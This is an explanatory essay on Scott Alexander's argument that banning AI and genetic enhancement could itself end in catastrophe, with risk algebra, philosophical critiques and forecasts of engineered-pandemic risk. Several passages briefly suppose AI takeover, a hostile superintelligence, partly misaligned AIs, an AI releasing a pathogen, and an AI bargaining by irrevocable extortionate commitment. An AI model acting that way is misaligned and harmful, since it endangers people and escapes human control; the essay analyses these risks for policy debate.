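# Gameboard-Flipping Technologies and the Case for and against Banning AI

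## What is a gameboard-flipping technology?

A gameboard-flipping technology is one that changes civilisation's situation so much that earlier forecasts of its long-run dangers no longer apply. The metaphor is of someone overturning the table during a board game that one side is slowly losing. The earlier positions of the pieces no longer matter, and nobody knows yet whether the new situation is better. The phrase comes from *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's 2023 essay on whether the world should halt AI development. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, spent only a paragraph on the idea, arguing that banning dangerous inventions could itself end in catastrophe, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

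### The 2023 debate, and what its participants meant by a pause

In March 2023 some 30,000 people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. That September Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism invited eleven people to debate the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The first essays appeared on 16 September, and Alexander summarized the exchange the following month. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause could work, whether it would help, and what "pause" meant.

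Nobody defended the six-month halt in the letter. Some wanted to halt just before AI becomes dangerous, for no longer than the leading laboratories' head start over their rivals, which Alexander called a surgical pause. David Manheim wanted a halt until governments had set up a regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop. Nora Belrose opposed any pause, partly because she expected research to move to countries that had not joined. They roughly agreed on how a pause would work. Governments would forbid models trained with more than a set amount of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI), such as the amount used to train GPT-4, but would allow smaller models. They would enforce the rule by tracking advanced chips.

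Alexander's argument uses two terms that need defining. A pause, or moratorium, is a halt that its makers intend to end, either on a set date or when stated conditions are met. A permanent ban is a prohibition that nobody ever lifts, whether or not anyone meant it to last. A single law can therefore turn out to be both. For example, a law might halt AI development until researchers can make AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend, which the field calls solving alignment. That law is a pause because it is meant to end, but if researchers never solve alignment, it is also a permanent ban, and nobody could have known this when it began.

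Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, pressed Alexander on this point in an email he printed under *Pause For Thought*. She wrote that most people asking for a pause want a long one, during which alignment might succeed or, if it proves impossible, humanity at least stays alive. Since Alexander seemed to expect civilisation to decline without AI, she wanted him to address the possibility that alignment is impossible. That case is hard for both of them, since his argument applies fully to a halt that waits on a condition nobody can meet, and barely at all to a pause of a few years.

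### The argument

Alexander wrote that if AI never arrives, he expects the future to be "short and grim". He thought people would most likely kill themselves off with synthetic biology, for example by engineering a pandemic virus. If they didn't, he expected some mix of economic and technological stagnation, rising totalitarianism and mob rule, collapsing birth rates, and dysgenics (a fall in the average genetic endowment for traits such as intelligence, which happens if people with less of it have more children). None of this worried him much day to day, because he thought these problems would become acute only after several generations, and that some new technology would "flip the gameboard" long before then.

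He then qualified this by saying that the bioweapon catastrophe or the social collapse does arrive if the world bans "all gameboard-flipping technologies". Besides AI, he wrote, "the only other one I know is genetic enhancement, which is even more bannable". Genetic enhancement means choosing or altering genes to raise traits such as intelligence or health above what would otherwise occur. Bannability is how feasible it is to stop everyone in the world from developing a technology and to keep them from resuming.

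Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Serious dangers are building up, and over a few generations they will reach a crisis.
2. A powerful technology would probably arrive before then and change the situation.
3. AI and genetic enhancement are the only technologies known to be capable of this.
4. If the world bans both and the bans hold, the dangers stay in place and run their course.

So a successful ban on both would probably end in disaster, even if each ban looked prudent when governments adopted it.

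The first premise combines slow dangers with a sudden one. Stagnation and falling birth rates do their damage gradually, so it makes sense to say that something else will happen first. But somebody could release an engineered pandemic in any given year, and in that case we can only hope that the rescuing technology comes before the release. Alexander himself has also played down some of the slow dangers. In an earlier essay, *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, he called the idea that underpopulation could drive humanity extinct "100% false" and said that even the milder version, in which life becomes unpleasant in some countries, doesn't belong at the top of any list of worries. The premise therefore depends heavily on the pandemic.

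The second premise depends on timing, and Alexander has since published his forecasts for AI. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he gave a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045, assuming no international pause and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. In the scenario he considers most likely, far more powerful systems follow in the late 2030s. If that is even roughly right, AI will reach that level well before any danger that takes three generations to develop.

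The fourth premise requires bans to last, and in 2023 Alexander doubted that a ban on AI would. Training methods and chips both keep improving, so eventually someone could train a dangerous system on a laptop, and he didn't think governments would be willing to do what was needed to stop this. He used an online forecasting tool that then predicted the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world, for 2040. Severely restricting everyone's access to compute in the tool delayed the date to 2070 at the latest. This reassured him, though not completely, because California had all but banned house-building, which nobody a century earlier had thought possible. Matthew Barnett, another participant, replied that housing is the wrong comparison because a ban on building in California works even if Nevada builds, whereas a ban on AI in the United States fails if someone trains the system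 in Switzerland. The argument is best read as a warning about a future that Alexander thought unlikely but could not rule out.

### The two estimates

Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. He thought that if AI doesn't arrive, there is at least a 50% chance that within a hundred years "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela". Both estimates are personal judgements, and he offered no model for either.

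The two figures also measure different things. The 20% is the chance that the world is destroyed. The 50% combines extinction with economic and political ruin like Venezuela's, which is terrible but which countries can recover from, and he didn't say how it divides between the two. He also gave the 50% on the condition only that AI never comes, although the argument is about banning both AI and genetic enhancement. That figure presumably already accounts for the chance that genetic enhancement would save the situation, so his number for a world that bans both should be somewhat higher.

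Alexander said that he did not have to support building AI as fast as possible just because 20% is smaller than 50%. He thought short, carefully designed pauses could greatly improve the odds of AI going well while adding little to the risk of collapse. The arithmetic supports the second claim. A 50% chance over a century, spread evenly, is a hazard rate (the probability of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet) of about 0.7%, so a two-year delay adds about 1.4 percentage points of risk. He was willing to try a surgical or regulatory pause, a strong one if many countries joined and otherwise a weaker one that would not put the West behind hostile states. Whether the 20% and 50% can be compared is a separate question.

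### What it takes to flip the board

A gameboard-flipping technology changes the capacities a civilisation brings to all its problems: how much intelligence it can apply to them, how quickly it does research, and how well its members can coordinate. It therefore bears on every threat a forecaster might list for the next century, whereas a vaccine removes one danger and does nothing about dictatorship or stagnation. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is the clearest example. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander described a version that, given its own labs and factories, could produce a century's worth of technological progress in one year. A forecast about birth rates in 2120 that assumes roughly today's technology would be useless in that world.

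A gameboard-flipping technology may change things for the worse. Alexander's 20% is the probability that the board flips and everybody dies. The concept therefore differs from that of a "pivotal act" in AI safety. Since about 2021, researchers in that field have generally reserved that term for actions, by a person or a machine, that upset the gameboard for the better, either securing a win for humanity or making one much more likely. A gameboard-flipping technology is also a capability rather than an action.

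The technology must also affect most of the dangers at once, so a large effect on the world isn't enough by itself. Cheap fusion power would change the world economy, but it is hard to see how it would help against an engineered virus or a government that has decided never to hold another election.

### Is a list of two too short?

Alexander wrote that genetic enhancement was the only other such technology he knew. The argument needs a stronger claim, because if a third technology could flip the board and nobody banned it, the dangers would not simply run their course.

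*Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists developments that might plausibly arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to learn and do the full range of tasks that people can). Kokotajlo was asking which of them would matter for AI safety and AI policy, which is a different question from Alexander's, and he warned that the list was a brainstorm. Even so, several entries look like possible flippers.

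Molecular nanotechnology is the most independent of them. Nanofactories, machines that build products at the molecular scale, could make most manufactured goods far cheaper and capital grow far faster. Kokotajlo also listed medical nanorobots among the consequences, so nanotechnology could help with stagnation and perhaps disease. But he listed new kinds of weaponry as well, so it too could flip the gameboard for better or worse.

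Whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer, would affect everything that intelligence affects. It needs accurate scanning, a good model of how neurons behave, and enough compute. In 2020 such a model was a long way off. As far as Kokotajlo knew, nobody could accurately simulate even the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, although biologists had mapped every connection in it. He classed emulation as a form of AGI, so a ban on all machine intelligence would cover it, and Alexander's list would still have two items. A ban that caps the compute used in training, which is what the 2023 debaters mostly had in mind, might not cover it, since an emulation copies a brain that has already learned.

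Other entries would change people and institutions. Direct links between brains and computers might speed up research. Better tools for coordination, such as improved voting systems or reliable lie detectors, might reduce conflict and improve collective judgement if most groups adopted them. That would be close to the opposite of the institutional decay that Alexander feared. Mass surveillance fails because it would reduce one danger on Alexander's list but increase another. It would make terrorism harder, presumably including bioterrorism, but make totalitarianism easier.

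More than two such technologies are therefore conceivable. But the third premise could survive in a weaker form, because a candidate rescues the situation only if it arrives within the century without help from AI. Nanofactories and emulation have both looked distant for decades. Much also depends on what a ban on AI would leave legal. Kokotajlo noted that narrow tools for research and development might help people reach several of the other technologies on his list, and a ban on only the largest models would leave many such tools in use. Alexander's argument is strongest against a ban broad enough to cover these tools as well as superintelligence.

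### Alexander's figures in 2026

Alexander returned to both sides of the comparison in *My AI Opinions*. He kept his 20% estimate but defined it more exactly as the chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. The figure is rounded. He thought the chance was a few points higher if no pause happens, and a few points lower after accounting for the possibility of a pause.

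He then added an estimate that was not in the 2023 essay. If those AIs do not eliminate humanity, he saw a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed anyway, because the AIs are partly misaligned, because they serve an abhorrent regime, or because a war or a bioweapon intervenes on the way to superintelligence. Combining the two estimates gives 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or a 44% chance of existential catastrophe in the usual sense, which covers both human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. This is more than double the number that people usually quote from him.

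On the other side, he imagined a thirty-year pause and gave what he called "fake numbers" for the chance that humanity destroys itself in the meantime. He put 5% each on bioweapons, nuclear weapons and social decline, for a total of about 15%. His older estimate of 50% a century, spread evenly, comes to about 19% over thirty years, so his overall estimate had changed little. The new figures cover only outright destruction and exclude the Venezuelan outcomes, which could account for the whole difference. In 2023 he considered synthetic biology the most likely cause of destruction and did not list nuclear war, but by 2026 he rated the two equally likely.

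He said that 15% is nearly as high as his figure for AI. He still thought a thirty-year pause would probably do more good than harm, partly because it might lower the risk of lesser catastrophes such as dictatorship and partly because it might not last the full thirty years. He called pauses of around five years "no-brainers".

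## How could one technology reset the risks a civilisation faces?

Alexander compares a danger that accumulates over the years with a gamble that civilisation takes once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named these two kinds of risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a given condition, so the total risk grows with time. Civilisation faces a step risk only once, during a transition such as the creation of superintelligence.

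Asteroids are the usual example of a state risk. As the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* explains, an asteroid is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could hit. That gives people a reason to end their exposure soon, for example by learning to deflect asteroids. The size of a step risk doesn't usually depend on how long the transition takes, so whether to hurry, wait or go slowly depends on the case.

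The same entry links state risks with nature and step risks with human activity, and infers that most existential risk comes from transitions. Engineered pandemics don't fit this pattern well. Learning to make a pandemic virus is a transition, but somebody could release one in any year afterwards. Nuclear arsenals are similar. Alexander's argument depends on the large man-made dangers lingering in this way, because if they were all step risks, a world could stay safe by refusing to take the dangerous steps.

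### How far the danger has to fall

Suppose a civilisation without the technology faces a constant hazard rate λ. Its chance of surviving T years is exp(−λT). If it builds the technology now, it runs a step risk p and afterwards faces a different hazard rate, μ. Its chance of surviving T years is then (1 − p)·exp(−μT).

Alexander roughly estimates a 50% chance of catastrophe over a century, which gives λ = ln 2 / 100, or about 0.69% a year, and a step risk of 20%. If the technology removes all later danger, μ is zero and the chance of surviving the century is 80%. If it leaves the old dangers unchanged, μ equals λ and the chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, which is worse than the 50% chance for a civilisation that never builds it. Building and not building give the same chance of survival when 0.8·exp(−100μ) = 0.5, which gives μ = ln(1.6)/100, or about 0.47% a year.

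A civilisation that survives the arrival of superintelligence must also face less danger afterwards. If the old dangers remain unchanged, it has taken a one-in-five chance of destruction for nothing. On these numbers, the technology has to cut the later hazard rate by about a third to make up for that risk.

More generally, building the technology improves the odds when λ − μ is greater than −ln(1 − p)/T. The required cut therefore depends on both the step risk and how far ahead one looks. With λ at 0.69% a year, these are the break-even values of μ:

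| Step risk | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.48% a year | 0.59% a year | 0.67% a year |
| 20% | 0.25% a year | 0.47% a year | 0.65% a year |
| 40% | none: even zero is too high | 0.18% a year | 0.59% a year |

At a step risk of 20%, no improvement is large enough to make up for that risk within 32 years. Over five centuries a very small improvement is enough to break even, but a civilisation at break-even has only a 3% chance of surviving that long, whichever choice it makes. Anyone who cares about the long future needs μ to be close to zero, not just a little below λ.

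The result depends more on the inputs than on the algebra. If only half of Alexander's 50% were extinction, and the rest economic and political ruin, λ would be 0.29% a year and the break-even μ would drop to about 0.06%, so the technology would have to remove more than three quarters of the danger. But Alexander expects the dangers to grow. If λ rises over the century from its present value, the total risk of going without the technology is larger than the constant rate implies, and the technology needs to remove a smaller share of the danger.

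### What could bring the rate down

The most direct way is to invent defences faster than threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, it would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. Their simplest model, which allows for ideas becoming harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work, implies that this much progress requires a roughly 600-fold increase in research effort over ten years. They conservatively project a ten-million-fold increase, which leaves a wide margin for the slow physical experiments that would hold back fields like drug development. Their suggested defences against pandemics are far-ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stocks of advanced protective equipment, and systems that identify and track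 new pathogens.

This assumes that defence can beat attack and that people will put the defences in place, for example by fitting lamps in buildings. For some weapons, attack may stay cheaper: MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a drone swarm currently costs far less to build and operate than to stop. A defence can also raise the danger. If a nuclear power built a missile shield that worked, it could strike first without fearing retaliation, and a rival that expected this might attack before the shield was ready.

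Better coordination could reduce the danger without any new defence. Rivals often fail to agree because each would have to reveal something that weakens its position. AI delegates could negotiate with full knowledge of both sides' secrets, report only the agreed deal and then erase the rest. This would help where the obstacle is secrecy or the time and expense of negotiating, but much less where the parties want incompatible things or each holds out for the larger share. Bostrom worried about this kind of holding out in *Superintelligence*. An AI that could bind itself irrevocably might commit, before anyone else moved, to rejecting any deal that gave it less than 99% of the gains. If two parties both made such commitments, they would reach no deal and might go to war.

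Agreements also need enforcement. MacAskill and Moorhouse think all major countries would probably prefer a world in which nobody develops biological weapons, but such a ban is very hard to verify and enforce. Privacy-preserving surveillance could check compliance, and automated "treaty bots" could enforce the terms. For this to work, governments would have to accept these systems, and the systems would have to keep enforcing the treaty rather than the wishes of whoever controls them. In the extreme case, a single authority would govern the world and manage every risk, an outcome Bostrom also considered. This might make extinction very unlikely, but a permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, even though it would count as a success under the survival formula.

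Settlement beyond Earth would instead spread people out so that one disaster could not reach everybody. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute, and that they could reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade. Each probe would carry the information and machinery to start a new civilisation. This assumes that the danger stays behind, as an asteroid would, but a hostile superintelligence could build probes of its own.

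### The time of perils

Before the current debate about AI, some writers believed that humanity was passing through a dangerous but temporary period. In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets acquiring the power to destroy themselves. Some limited its use and survived what he called "the time of perils", while others perished. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that we live at the hinge of history, an unusually influential period. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He hoped humanity would become wise enough to handle its new powers.

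Thorstad (2022) objected in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that a large and lasting fall in risk needs its own argument. People who think risk is high now mostly think so because new technology has made destruction easier. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning seems to imply that risk will rise.

Thorstad, also a philosopher, was arguing against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, and that claim does depend on a very large fall in risk. If humanity faces a constant 20% risk of extinction each century, its expected future is worth only four centuries like the present one, compared with nearly a thousand at 0.1%. Thorstad also calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The cut is worth 160 centuries of human life if the perilous period lasts two centuries and risk then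 drops to 0.01% a century, but only three if the period lasts twenty centuries.

Alexander's argument requires much less than this. The break-even hazard rate of 0.47% a year is about a 37% risk per century, thousands of times higher than the 0.01% in Thorstad's most favourable case. Someone could accept everything Thorstad wrote about astronomical value and still think that superintelligence would cut risk by a third.

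Even so, some of Thorstad's objections to particular routes out of danger also apply to superintelligence. He thought the appeal to wisdom lacked detail. For example, one of the virtues Ord hoped humanity would acquire was unity. Many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so merging them into a single actor would enlarge the group each government cares about by a factor of twenty at most. Thorstad considered that far too small to support the astronomical claim. It would be more than enough for Alexander's purposes if governments turned the extra concern into safety, but that is far from certain.

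Thorstad thought the economic route was probably the best. It comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper *Existential risk and growth*, which divides the economy into a consumption sector and a safety sector. Risk rises with the output of the consumption sector and falls with that of the safety sector. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources optimally moves workers and research into safety. Under a range of assumptions, risk first rises and then falls towards zero.

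Thorstad replied that the dangers people fear most come from technology rather than consumption, and that the safety sector can create dangers too, since a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Real societies also don't allocate resources optimally, because each country would rather leave the expense to others. Superintelligence might help with this if it made enforceable agreements easier to reach. It would also make the world rich quickly, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that rising incomes lead societies to spend more on safety and make war less likely. They add that this helps most if the wealth arrives before the catastrophic dangers do, though nobody has shown that it would.

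As for space, Ord estimates natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, a tiny part of his total of one in six. Settling Mars would protect humanity from asteroids but not from most of the risks that worry him. Thorstad doubted that a few Martian colonists could defeat a machine able to take control of all life on Earth. He allowed that settlements light years apart might get years of warning before a catastrophe spread between them, but thought it would take many millennia to build them. He disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse here mainly about how fast technology will advance. If their industrial forecasts are even close, it would take far less time than he thought.

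Thorstad did not examine the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils. He mentioned it in a footnote, gave Bostrom's single governing authority as an example, and said the questions it raises were too difficult for one paper. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023), a later version of the argument, still treats the time of perils as a questionable assumption. His work therefore has mixed implications for Alexander's argument. It shows that nobody is entitled to assume μ will be low. But if wisdom, economic growth and space settlement are all unlikely to make the world safe, then a world that gives up superintelligence has fewer ways to become safe.

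### Bostrom's urn of inventions

A yearly hazard rate describes danger crudely if the danger comes with particular inventions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is "easy nukes", a world in which nuclear explosives are simple to make. They are in fact hard to make, but nobody could have known this before investigating the physics.

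The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilisation will eventually acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom called the semi-anarchic default condition. He meant roughly the present situation, in which states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can force countries to cooperate, and some people would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one. Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that global economic output falls by more than half for over a decade.

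If Bostrom is right, λ could still jump under a ban on AI and genetic enhancement, because biologists, chemists and engineers would keep drawing from the urn and might draw a black ball. His remedy is much stronger preventive policing and global governance. To illustrate how far this might have to go, he described a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear, which would record continuously while AI checked the recordings for signs of danger. The scheme would itself need AI, though nothing as capable as superintelligence.

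Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, objected that the colour of a ball is not fixed, because whether an invention is deadly depends on what people have already invented. Cheap, effective vaccines or better protective equipment could make an engineered virus survivable, and if they came first, the virus would not be a black ball. He therefore modelled progress as a set of dangers and antidotes in which the order of arrival is what matters.

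The simplest version of Tabarrok's model has one black ball and one white ball that is its antidote. If people draw one at a time, they have an even chance of drawing the black ball first. If they draw both together, they have the antidote as soon as they face the danger. If they draw neither, they stagnate until a natural disaster wipes out the species. Tabarrok concluded that a broad advance on many fronts lowers risk. He thought faster progress would help too, because if a civilisation can survive for a while after drawing a black ball, speeding everything up shortens the wait for the antidote.

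Tabarrok also thought Bostrom's world government would itself be a catastrophic risk, because it would have every incentive to crush dissent and seek out dangerous weapons to stay in power. When a commenter objected that Bostrom had discussed these drawbacks and had never claimed the scheme was desirable overall, Tabarrok conceded that his wording had been a little careless but still thought the narrower claim about risk was wrong.

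The objection to the urn seems right to me as far as independence goes, since vaccines plainly do change how dangerous a virus is.

The conclusion that faster is safer also depends on Tabarrok's assumptions that every danger has an antidote and that a civilisation with all possible technologies would be stable. Neither is known to be true. In his model, an antidote also works as soon as someone invents it. His warning that clumsy regulation blocks antidotes along with dangers is the most useful part for Alexander's argument. Superintelligence could be both a black ball and the antidote to most of the others, in which case a ban would block the antidote along with the danger.

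### A century of inventions in ten years

An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI and then other technologies, would produce many of the inventions still to be made within a short time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new dangers to arrive in quick succession, some of them before any aligned superintelligence exists to help. They therefore reject the common view that everything depends on alignment because an aligned superintelligence would solve the remaining problems.

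Their list starts with pathogens designed to spread faster, lie dormant longer and kill nearly everyone they infect. It also includes armed drones the size of insects, and enough of them for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. Much greater industrial capacity could produce nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's, and atomic-scale manufacturing could produce all of these weapons and perhaps new ones. They also describe political dangers. For instance, a dictator with an automated army would no longer need soldiers' loyalty. They think the technology explosion would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe "for many years".

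They imagine the last century compressed into a decade. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the negotiators had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. People and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. This weakens Tabarrok's case for speed, since even a quickly invented antidote would still have to wait for legislation, manufacturing and construction.

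MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace. A slower world would eventually develop many of the same inventions. If the risk comes from each invention rather than from each year that passes, faster progress raises the yearly risk but not necessarily the total. The extra danger comes from having less time to respond.

The survival formula shows how much later risk would cancel the benefit of building superintelligence. With λ at 0.69% a year and a 20% step risk, building and abstaining give the same chance of surviving a century if the yearly risks after the step add up to 47%, however they are spread out. Suppose the 20% covers only AI takeover, and new weapons then create a risk of 2% a year for ten years. That decade uses up 20 of the 47 percentage points, so the risk over the remaining ninety years must average less than 0.30%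 a year for building to be safer. If the risk during that decade is 4.7% a year instead, it uses up all 47 points, and building does no better than abstaining even if the following ninety years are perfectly safe.

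## How likely is an engineered pandemic if advanced AI is never built?

Alexander considered synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms from manufactured DNA, the danger most likely to end a civilisation without AI. A terrorist group might release a virus more contagious and lethal than any natural one, or a weapons laboratory might let one escape.

Forecasters have few large biological attacks to learn from. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people spent five months forecasting disasters. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams noted one twentieth-century case in which a state killed more than a thousand people with a bioweapon, Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War. She knew of no suspected attack that had killed 100,000 people, unless the besiegers of Caffa in 1346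 brought the Black Death to Europe, which historians doubt.

### Why the risk may be growing

Companies make DNA to order, and the price has fallen from several dollars per letter of genetic code around 2000 to less than ten cents. Skill also spreads, as work that once took a leading laboratory becomes a published method, then a commercial kit, then an exercise for students.

Suppose N people are able to make a pandemic virus, and each has the same small chance q of releasing one in a given year. The chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − q)^N, which is close to Nq when Nq is small. If the number of people with the ability grows tenfold, the yearly risk also rises about tenfold, even if nobody becomes more malicious. The real increase could be smaller or larger, because the newcomers will differ from career virologists, who have worked for years under supervision and have a lot to lose.

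Most teams in the tournament expected technology to let more people make dangerous pathogens, and several forecasters thought attack would be easier than defence. But they disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus both lethal and contagious enough. Many also doubted that anyone would have much reason to use one, because an epidemic can't be aimed at one army and states already have bombs. The exceptions they named were a country that wants a deterrent but has no nuclear weapons, and a group that wants to kill everybody.

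### The estimates

The best-known estimate is from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which puts the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in thirty. This is one philosopher's judgement, and it covers a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. It is the highest of six published estimates that Williams compared, though the six concern slightly different outcomes.

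The tournament had 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts, 14 of them in biological risk. The organisers worried that discussing how to exterminate humanity might inspire someone to try it, so they kept the worst biological outcomes out of the main tournament. They asked about them only in surveys before and after it, where forecasters gave no written reasons. Catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Only seven of the 14 biorisk experts completed the final survey.

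Three years later, in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the probability of a much smaller event in 2028, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

The table lists these figures alongside Alexander's 2026 figure for bioweapons. The last column extends each figure to a century by assuming a constant yearly rate, which is the simplest assumption but may not be realistic.

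| Who | Event | Estimate | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 3.3% in 100 years | 3.3% |
| Tournament biorisk experts | Extinction | 1% by 2100 | 1.3% |
| Tournament biorisk experts | A tenth of humanity dies | 3% by 2100 | 3.8% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | 0.01% by 2100 | 0.01% |
| Tournament superforecasters | A tenth of humanity dies | 0.8% by 2100 | 1.0% |
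| Experts in the 2025 survey | More than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% in 2028 | 26% |
| Alexander in 2026 | Humanity destroys itself with bioweapons | 5% in 30 years | 16% |

The 26% doesn't support Alexander's 50% chance of ruin, because 100,000 deaths, or about one person in 80,000, would fall far short of ruin. Covid-19 killed at least seven million people, and civilisation carried on. Apart from Alexander's own figure, the highest estimate for anything resembling ruin is the experts' 3.8% chance that a tenth of humanity dies, and even that need not be permanent ruin. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe, and Europe recovered. A 50% chance over a century implies a yearly risk about eighteen times higher than the experts' 3.8% implies, and about twenty times higher than Ord's estimate implies.

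By Alexander's later numbers, bioweapons account for only about a quarter of the yearly risk behind his 50% estimate. The rest has to come from nuclear war, social decline and the Venezuelan outcomes. If Ord is right about pandemics, they account for about a twentieth of the yearly risk, and would take about 660 years to add up to the 20% risk that Alexander assigns to AI.

The tournament's totals for all causes combined are also well below 50%. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Those totals include disasters caused by AI but leave out slow economic and political decline.

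It is unclear how far to trust any of these forecasters. The organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would persuade each other, but as Alexander recounted in *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups failed to converge. On extinction by an engineered pathogen, the superforecasters cut their estimate tenfold during the tournament while the experts raised theirs slightly, which left a hundredfold gap. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, so they may be less reliable on questions about 2100. The institute recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams agreed in reply to a reader that these experts were probably more worried than the field as a whole.

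The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, lower than the superforecasters', yet they gave a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Perhaps they never compared the two answers. Williams suggested that they instead had in mind routes that the questions about attacks left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. In that case, part of their 3% is a risk from AI and would disappear if advanced AI were never built.

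### What AI adds to the risk

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might help an attacker plan, learn laboratory skills or find out why an experiment failed. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a median estimate of the yearly risk that rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that AI has multiplied the yearly risk by five and that a world without it would be far safer.

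But the evidence at the time was weak. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) and called it nascent and often speculative. Most studies tested what people or models could write down, but making a virus also takes hands-on laboratory skill.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, to work in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that resemble the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was one that doesn't cause disease. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI tools. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic,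 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous answers. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and over the weeks the AI users came to think less of the AI's help. The models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that novices have trouble spotting.

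But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is decent evidence against a fivefold improvement for novices in mid-2025, but AI could still have helped them modestly. The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would face, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one project.

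Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median prediction was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off at 30% and 40%. After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Based on their answers, the median would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without.

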